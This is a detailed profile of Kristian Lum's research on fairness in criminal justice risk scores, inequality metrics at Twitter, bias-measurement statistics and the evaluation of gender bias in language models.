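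Mitchell and her coauthors also distinguish three problems that people call biased data. A sample may not represent the population, as when a model learns only from defendants whom judges released. A measurement may be wrong in different ways for different groups, as happens with rearrest. And data can be complete and accurate but still record an unjust society, a problem that may have no technical solution. Lum made a similar distinction in a 2020 Carnegie Council panel discussion, *Los límites técnicos de la ética de la IA*, and called completely removing bias from data "a fool's errand." She recommended documenting whose view of the world the data reflect and what checks people have made.

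Standard performance measures also rest on the assumptions that each decision is separate, that the same error harms everyone equally and that all decisions can be evaluated at once. The first assumption fails in Lum's earlier model, where imprisonment is contagious. Mitchell and colleagues do not recommend one definition of fairness for every use, because they think a formula has no meaning outside the setting where people apply it.

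### Removing race from the inputs

In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017; published in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2019), Johndrow and Lum rejected both standards in the COMPAS dispute for rearrest prediction, because both depend on rearrest being a fair measure of reoffending. They argued that, without good evidence on how reoffending differs by race, the reasonable starting assumption is that it doesn't. The scores should then have the same distribution in every racial group, a standard called demographic parity.

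Leaving race out of the model does not achieve this, because age and prior arrests are correlated with race. Johndrow and Lum instead change the inputs. For a continuous variable, the new value is

x̃ = F⁻¹(F_z(x))

where x is the person's original value and F_z(x) is the share of their racial group, z, with that value or a lower one. F⁻¹ turns this percentile back into a value, using one common distribution for everyone. Johndrow and Lum suggest the distribution for all groups combined.

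Suppose the 80th percentile of prior arrests is 6 in group A, 3 in group B and 4 in the whole population. A person at the 80th percentile of either group gets an adjusted value of 4. This value measures how long someone's record is compared with others of the same race, but the model can no longer use it to infer their race.

Counts such as prior arrests need an extra step because many people share the same value. If 40 percent of a group have no prior arrests, the program gives each of them a random percentile between 0 and 40. Johndrow and Lum create 50 adjusted datasets and average the predictions to reduce the effect of this randomness. They also adjust the variables in sequence, because a combination of variables can reveal race even when no single variable does. They adjust age first, then prior arrests given race and adjusted age, and so on through juvenile records and sex.

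They tested the method on ProPublica's Broward County data, using those six variables to predict rearrest within two years. Without the adjustment, a model that did not use race as an input still gave Black defendants much higher scores. With it, the score distributions were nearly identical across races. Accuracy fell slightly, with the area under the curve (AUC) dropping from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who was rearrested above a random person who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But these figures measure accuracy in predicting rearrest, and the argument for the method is that rearrest data are biased. Nobody knows how the adjustment affected the prediction of actual crime.

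The adjustment also lowered the false alarm rate from 24 to 18 percent for Black defendants and raised it from 13 to 22 percent for White defendants. The model became less fair by Northpointe's standard, because among people predicted to be rearrested, the share who actually were rose from 71 to 75 percent for Black defendants and fell from 67 to 63 percent for White defendants.

A common objection to methods like this is that people with equal records may get different scores. In the example above, suppose 4 prior arrests is the 70th percentile in group A and the 90th in group B. If those percentiles correspond to 3 and 7 arrests in the whole population, the method changes 4 arrests to 3 for someone in group A and to 7 for someone in group B. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, acknowledge this conflict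 between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, which also affects their own method.

The best reply is that the same number of arrests may not reflect the same amount of crime. If police arrest people in group A more readily, 4 arrests there reflect less crime than 4 arrests in group B. But this justifies removing only the part of the gap that policing explains, and the adjustment removes all of it. The assumption of equal risk is hardest to defend for serious violence. Berk and his coauthors argue that overpolicing doesn't cause the racial disparity in homicides and shootings, and point to easy access to firearms and long-term disadvantage.

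Their alternative is to train a model only on White defendants and then map Black defendants' records onto the White distribution. This leaves forecasts for White defendants unchanged and avoids the rise in false alarms seen in Broward County, but it doesn't address the objection about equal records.

Lum has since criticized how her field uses the Broward data. In *It's COMPASlicated*, she, Bao, Zhou and other colleagues object that researchers often use the COMPAS dataset as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing methods, without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

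### Advice to cities and a national task force

New York's supervised release program lets some defendants avoid jail before trial. CJA built a tool for the mayor's office to screen defendants by their risk of felony rearrest, and a "high" rating made a person ineligible. Lum and Shah evaluated the tool with CJA's cooperation.

Lum and Shah began with the data, which covered people arrested in the first half of 2009, during the peak years of the city's stop-and-frisk policy. A federal court later found that police had applied the policy in a racially discriminatory way. In Manhattan, the dataset had 4.51 felony drug arrests per 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 per 1,000 White residents. Lum and Shah could not tell how much of that difference came from policing and how much from drug activity, because the data did not show which arrests had begun with a stop.

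The tool was about equally accurate for each group, with AUCs of 0.64 for White, 0.66 for Black and 0.68 for Hispanic defendants. It failed the other common tests that compare groups. Among people with no felony rearrest, it had rated 7 percent of Black and 3 percent of White defendants as high risk. Overall, it rated about 11 percent of Black and 5 percent of White defendants as high risk.

Another test showed a disparity in the opposite direction. In every category except the lowest, White defendants were less likely to be rearrested than Black or Hispanic defendants with the same rating. Someone who trusts the arrest data could call this bias against White people, but it could also be seen as a partial correction for overpolicing if the data aren't trustworthy. CJA's report on its methods did not mention such a correction as an aim.

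Lum and Shah also found a statistical error. The model could learn only from people whom judges had released, so its designers tried to correct for each person's chance of being in the data. They calculated this chance by adding two probabilities, which gave values as high as 2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. A more basic question was whether the city should exclude high-risk people at all. Nobody had tested whether they might benefit from supervision as much as others, or more.

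In mid-2019, a few months before this evaluation came out, the city changed the threshold for "high" risk, which made many more people eligible. The change therefore can't be credited to the published report.

Lum has also consulted for several city governments on policy and risk assessment, according to the Warren Center. The UChicago Data Science Institute says she worked with judicial districts and public defender organizations in New York and Philadelphia, but gives no details of the Philadelphia work. She was also a member of the MacArthur Foundation's Pretrial Risk Management Project. Its members reviewed drafts of the foundation's *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), though the paper's authors alone were responsible for its content.

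More recently, Lum joined a national task force on AI organized by the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, chairs the group, which also includes police officials, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. In October 2025 it published five principles, listed in the Council's *National Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Guiding Principles* (2025): AI systems in criminal justice should be safe and reliable, confidential and secure, effective and helpful, fair and just, and democratic and accountable. Under these principles, agencies should adopt a tool only when it demonstrably improves outcomes or efficiency. The New York evaluation had found no such improvement for the highest-risk defendants.

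The task force then produced a guide to help agencies decide whether and how to use an AI tool. The Council on Criminal Justice also lists three case studies that apply the guide to hypothetical situations: public defenders using general-purpose AI, police drafting reports from body camera audio, and prisons classifying inmates. The whole group produced the guide and case studies, and Lum's own part in them is not public.

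### Founding FAccT

Lum was a founding member of the executive committee of the FAccT conference, which first met in 2018 under the name FAT*. The organizers wanted computer scientists to meet journalists, advocates and people who had been through the justice system. At the first conference, Lum and Elizabeth Bender, a Legal Aid attorney, held a tutorial with an innocent man who had been arrested and could not afford bail.

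He explained that innocent people in his position often plead guilty because it gets them out of jail sooner. This probably explains the effect Lum had measured in the bail study. Bender said it was hard to prepare a defense for someone held at Rikers Island, New York's main jail complex, because a lawyer might spend two hours on a bus each way for a 30-minute meeting.

The UChicago Data Science Institute, apparently describing the same session, says the guest was detained based on an algorithmic risk assessment. HRDAG mentions only bail. Both accounts may be true, since a judge can look at a score before setting bail. Lum considers the session one of her main contributions because she thinks it changed how researchers in the room approached the subject.

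She describes her role as "sort of a translator." Advocates bring her concerns about a technology, and she turns them into questions that statisticians and engineers can work on. She tries to stay critical while looking for practical improvements, even when these don't resolve every concern.

In December 2017, Lum published an essay that, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2018), was widely read and described harassment she had experienced at academic conferences as a doctoral student at Duke and as a faculty member at Virginia Tech.

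The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies named Lum an Emerging Leader in Statistics, and the National Academy of Sciences made her a Kavli Fellow.

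## How has she measured harm from social media and language models?

The fairness measures in the debate over court risk scores require a single model to test and data on each person's race or sex. At Twitter, dozens of models could influence which tweets a person saw, and the company did not know most users' race. Lum therefore worked on measures that did not need this information, and on errors in the measures that did. She later tested whether standard measures of bias in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict how the models behave in realistic use.

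### The META team at Twitter

Lum led the development of new equality measures on Twitter's META team. The team used these to check whether changes to Twitter's content algorithms suppressed the voices of less popular accounts, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute. The Berkman Klein Center says Rumman Chowdhury led the team, whose researchers and engineers worked to identify and reduce algorithmic harms on the platform.

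In early November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk took over Twitter, Gizmodo found tweets from around half a dozen members of the team who said the layoffs had affected them. According to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*, Twitter let the entire team go. Amnesty International USA (2022) objected to this and to the reported layoffs of the company's human rights team. The University of Chicago's account leaves it unclear whether Twitter laid Lum off or she resigned.

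### Measuring unequal attention

The team's main paper on inequality, *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022), uses measures from economics. It treats attention as a kind of income and measures how unevenly Twitter distributed it among people who posted. Lum was one of the paper's eight authors.

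Suppose ten accounts share 100 views. One account gets 91 views and the others get one each, so the top tenth of accounts holds 91 percent of the views. Another measure, the Gini coefficient, compares every account with every other:

Gini = Σ|vᵢ − vⱼ| / (2 × N × total views)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the views of two accounts, N is the number of accounts, and the sum counts each pair twice. Nine pairs differ, each by 90 views, so the coefficient is (2 × 9 × 90) / (2 × 10 × 100) = 0.81. The coefficient is 0 when every account gets the same number of views and near 1 when very few accounts get almost all the views.

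Lazovich and colleagues applied these and other measures to more than 100 million authors who tweeted in August 2021. They counted a view when at least half of a tweet was on screen for at least half a second. They also counted likes, retweets, replies and other reactions. For every type of engagement, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1 percent of authors received more than 70 percent of the total. The researchers preferred the top 1 percent's share because it is easy to explain and differed clearly between types of engagement. They often could not calculate ratios between the top and bottom fifths, because the bottom fifth had received nothing.

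The measures also helped locate the source of the inequality. Views were more unequal when Twitter recommended tweets from accounts a reader did not follow. The difference was largest among authors with few followers and almost disappeared among those with the most. Lazovich and colleagues think this is because many of these recommendations spread through the network of followers. An author who gains one follower may also reach that person's followers, so already popular accounts gain more.

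They could not separate the algorithm's effect from the structure of the network. An outside study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, gives some evidence of the algorithm's effect. Among the accounts its participants followed, the Gini coefficient was 0.72 for tweets published and 0.83 for tweets shown. Part of the inequality exists because some accounts tweet much more than others, but Twitter's selection of tweets added to it.

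These measures don't show how equally attention should be distributed. The Gini coefficient in the ten-account example is 0.81 whether the popular account belongs to a trusted reporter or a spammer. Lazovich and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are useful only where less inequality would be an improvement.

The measures also cannot replace comparisons between demographic groups. Suppose four accounts get 40, 40, 10 and 10 views, and two belong to women and two to men. If both popular accounts belong to men, men average 40 views and women 10. If each group has one popular account, both average 25. The Gini coefficient is 0.3 in both cases.

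### When chance looks like bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common ways of summarizing differences between groups exaggerate those differences, especially when some groups are small.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90 percent for every group, and testers check it on 100 cases from each. By chance, it might get 93 right in one group and 86 in another. The standard error, the typical size of these chance deviations, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. With ten groups, the best and worst results will be about 9 points apart on average, even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. The summary measures count a deviation in either direction as a disparity, so the errors do not cancel out.

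Lum, Zhang and Bower's correction uses the variance, which is based on the squared distance of each group's result from the average. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

so testers can estimate the true variance by subtracting the last term. In the example, the observed variance will average 9 squared percentage points and the squared standard error is also 9, which leaves zero. If the observed variance were 25, the corrected variance would be 16, and the typical spread between groups would fall from 5 points to 4. The correction dates from the 1950s, and statisticians also use it when they combine the results of separate studies.

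Testers also need a margin of error. A common method, bootstrapping, draws many new samples from the test data and repeats the calculation on each. But every new sample adds a second round of chance variation, so the original correction removes only about half of the noise. Lum, Zhang and Bower therefore subtract a larger amount for each sample, the average across groups of

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

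where p is a group's accuracy in the new sample and n is its number of cases. For an accuracy of 90 percent and 100 cases, this is about 17.9 squared points instead of 9. They tested the method in four simulated scenarios. The 95 percent intervals contained the true variance in at most 15 percent of runs with no correction and at most 68 percent with the original one. With the double correction, the figure was between 93 and almost 100 percent.

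The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum, Zhang and Bower trained a model on the Adult Income dataset, a standard test for fairness methods, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified seemed to differ by race and age. After applying it, they could no longer rule out that the share was the same across groups. A developer who relied on the uncorrected result might have made the model less accurate for everyone to close a gap that may not have existed.

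However, Lum, Zhang and Bower warn that a small measured disparity does not guarantee that a system is fair. People over 85 made up 0.1 percent of the test data, or about 15 people, and probably few of them were high earners. A large disparity could easily go unnoticed in a group that small.

After leaving Twitter, Lum helped test whether overall inequality could serve as a proxy for gaps between demographic groups when a company has no demographic data. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 269 million tweets from about 174,600 Americans whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. For each day of 2021, it compared the inequality of likes and retweets with the average gap between groups.

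The two tended to rise and fall together. Their rank correlation was as high as 0.61 for groups defined by one characteristic, such as race or age, and 0.78 for groups defined by two. It was weaker for the ratio between the lowest and highest groups, and not significant for political views.

Some of this correlation may be automatic, because one viral tweet raises both that day's Gini coefficient and the average for every group its author belongs to. Ghosh and colleagues also used one of the measures that Lum, Zhang and Bower had found to exaggerate gaps, without correcting it. They acknowledge that only an experiment could show whether making Twitter more equal overall would reduce the gaps between groups, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports.

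### Is there a neutral feed?

Public debate about social media often concerns "amplification," the extra reach that an algorithm gives to some content. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lum and Tomo Lazovich argue that nobody can measure this properly without a neutral feed for comparison, and that real platforms don't have one. The usual calculation is

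amplification = views under the platform's algorithm / views under a neutral algorithm

The neutral algorithm is usually a feed that shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. But account suggestions, search results and earlier versions of the main feed have influenced whom people follow. Lum and Lazovich therefore regard "the algorithm" as the whole system, including content moderation, business rules and users' own behavior.

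Suppose a platform has promoted certain accounts for years. They now get 400 views a day and would have had 100 without the promotion. The promotion also brought them followers, so a newest-first feed would now give them 400 views too. Comparing the two feeds gives an amplification of 400 / 400 = 1, meaning none, but the true figure is 400 / 100 = 4.

Lum and Lazovich showed this effect in a simulation of 100 users with similar interests. The algorithm gave some accounts an unfair boost, and users had a 5 percent chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds with a constant boost, the calculation showed no amplification, however large the boost. If the algorithm had been fair in the past, the calculation would have shown that a large boost gave the favored accounts about four times as many views. When the boost was smaller than in the past, the favored accounts even seemed to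 be at a disadvantage.

The simulation probably overstates the problem, because its users follow accounts at random. Real users choose accounts partly because they like them, so the list of accounts they follow partly reflects what they want to see. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that their model is very simple. They also call a 2021 study of politicians' reach on Twitter, which used the newest-first feed for comparison, the best measurement of amplification so far.

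Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* offers a more practical approach, in which researchers choose a baseline that suits their purpose and describe it precisely. They might use a newest-first feed, randomly selected posts or the previous version of the algorithm. This works for narrower questions, such as what an update changed since last month's version, but that comparison can't show how much an account has benefited from years of promotion.

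Lum and Lazovich suggest avoiding the comparison. A platform can count how many people see harmful content. To find out whether exposure is unfair, it can track inequality between authors or groups alongside readers' satisfaction. Tracking satisfaction is meant to stop a platform from spreading exposure more evenly by showing people posts they don't enjoy.

### Do bias benchmarks predict realistic use?

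At the University of Chicago, Lum examined whether standard tests of bias in language models are useful. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call many of these "trick tests" because the tests use contrived situations designed to bring out biased answers. They propose instead to test models on realistic tasks where bias could cause a specific harm, an approach they call RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects").

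They compared the two approaches on bias about gender and occupation. One standard test, adapted from the WinoBias benchmark, has the model identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased model finds the right answer more easily when the physician is "he" than when the physician is "she." Another test gives the model an occupation followed by "is" and measures the probability that the next word is male or female.

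For the realistic tasks, the models wrote:

- bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job
- short profiles of imaginary users of a product, which designers use to think about customers' needs
- simple paragraphs for people learning English

Each task covered 40 occupations, with 30 or 64 texts per occupation depending on the model. Lum and her coauthors counted the pronouns in each text to classify its subject as male or female.

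They then calculated three measures for both kinds of test. "Stereotype" measures how closely the results match the usual gender of each occupation. "Neutrality" is the average distance from an even split between male and female in each occupation, and "skew" is the overall tendency toward men or women. A model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman has zero skew across the two jobs, but is as far from neutral as possible.

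The study included seven models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three measures in the standard tests. If those tests predicted realistic behavior, it should also have been the least biased in the nine combinations of three measures and three realistic tasks. It was the least biased in only two: neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Choosing one of the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average. The pattern was similar for the Google models. Results on the realistic tasks also did not agree much with each other, so a model that is fairly balanced in bedtime stories may not be in user profiles.

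This is good evidence against choosing a model by its score on these tests, but weaker evidence about bias benchmarks in general, because nine comparisons among three models could miss a moderate relationship. The team did not test the Bias Benchmark for QA, which they say Google and Anthropic used on their own models. They wrote the prompts themselves because little data on real use was public, and they did not measure whether biased stories affect children. The models are now several generations old.

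A later study of newer models also found a difference between how models answer direct questions and how they act. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, in two ways. In the direct test, they described a decision, such as evacuating before a possible flood, and asked which gender, race or political group the person most likely belonged to. The model could answer "unknown." In the other test, the model generated 100 characters from each group and made the decision for each of them.

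The characters' decisions differed significantly between groups in nearly all the simulations. More advanced models showed less bias in the direct test but more in the simulations. This supports Lum's doubts about simple questions, but the simulation is also an artificial test. When the model invented a character, the researchers asked it to describe how likely that person was to evacuate, which may encourage stereotypes. The simulated gaps generally matched the direction of those found in studies of real people, but were much larger.

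### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

A general-purpose model is hard to call fair if its bias changes from task to task. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that established definitions of fairness either do not apply to large language models (LLMs) or cannot be met in practice.

The simplest definition of fairness requires a model not to use characteristics such as race or gender. Johndrow and Lum had already found that removing race from a table of court data was not enough, because other variables reveal it. In ordinary text, even removing these characteristics is a problem, because it can remove information the reader needs. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, Alice found a trip to South America easy because of her childhood in Portugal. Without the reference to Portugal, the reader can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil,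 where people speak Portuguese. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from text that mentions none of them.

Another definition of fairness concerns the people who produce content. A search engine can treat coffee shops fairly by giving each a reasonable share of exposure. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, a language model can answer with information from several websites without sending visitors to any of them, so an equal share of exposure means little.

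Fairness definitions that compare error rates between groups need a specific population and decision. A court tool might serve one county, but people everywhere use a language model for all kinds of tasks. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no useful model can be fair across every possible population. The relevant characteristics also change with the task. A bank may need to ignore gender when it decides on a loan, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex. A model with all such information removed would be of little use. A system that combines two fair models may also be unfair, and many AI products combine several models.

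Much of this argument is about guarantees for every use, but testing a single use is still possible. A company that uses a language model only to screen job applications knows who applied and what the model recommended, so it can compare groups as it would with any other model. Anthis and colleagues accept this and recommend more tests for specific uses. The word "impossibility" in their title is too strong, since they also write that their argument is not mathematical, that new definitions might avoid the problems, and that they did not measure how close a model could come to meeting the existing ones.

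A general-purpose model might also adapt to its task, ignoring gender in a loan application and considering it in medical advice. Anthis and colleagues think models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in this way. They cite a 2023 experiment in which models did much better on bias benchmarks after researchers told them to avoid harmful outputs. But the RUTEd study gives reason to doubt that better benchmark scores mean less bias in realistic use.

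Both papers call for more public data on how people use language models. Anthis and colleagues think developers have a responsibility to share it with outside researchers. They also suggest using AI to help test models, since people cannot check every combination of users and tasks by hand. However, they warn that the AI tester may have its own biases.

### Evaluation at Google DeepMind

Lum now works for one of the developers that these recommendations address, and her team there studies more than bias.

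In June 2025, she gave a keynote titled "Making AI Evaluations That Matter" at the FAccT conference in Athens. In the abstract published by ACM FAccT, she argues that the evaluations used to guide model development miss the most serious effects they are supposed to measure, particularly for bias and fairness. She proposes making them more realistic and building research on human and societal impacts into benchmarks. Developers already use benchmark scores to improve their models, so better benchmarks could steer the models toward behavior that benefits people, or at least does not prevent good outcomes.

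Neither the abstract nor the two language-model papers take a position on wider questions of AI safety, such as whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The closest connection is Anthis and colleagues' suggestion that methods developers already use to align models with human preferences, such as training on people's ratings of answers, could also make the models fairer. They add that those ratings come from particular people, whose biases the model may learn.
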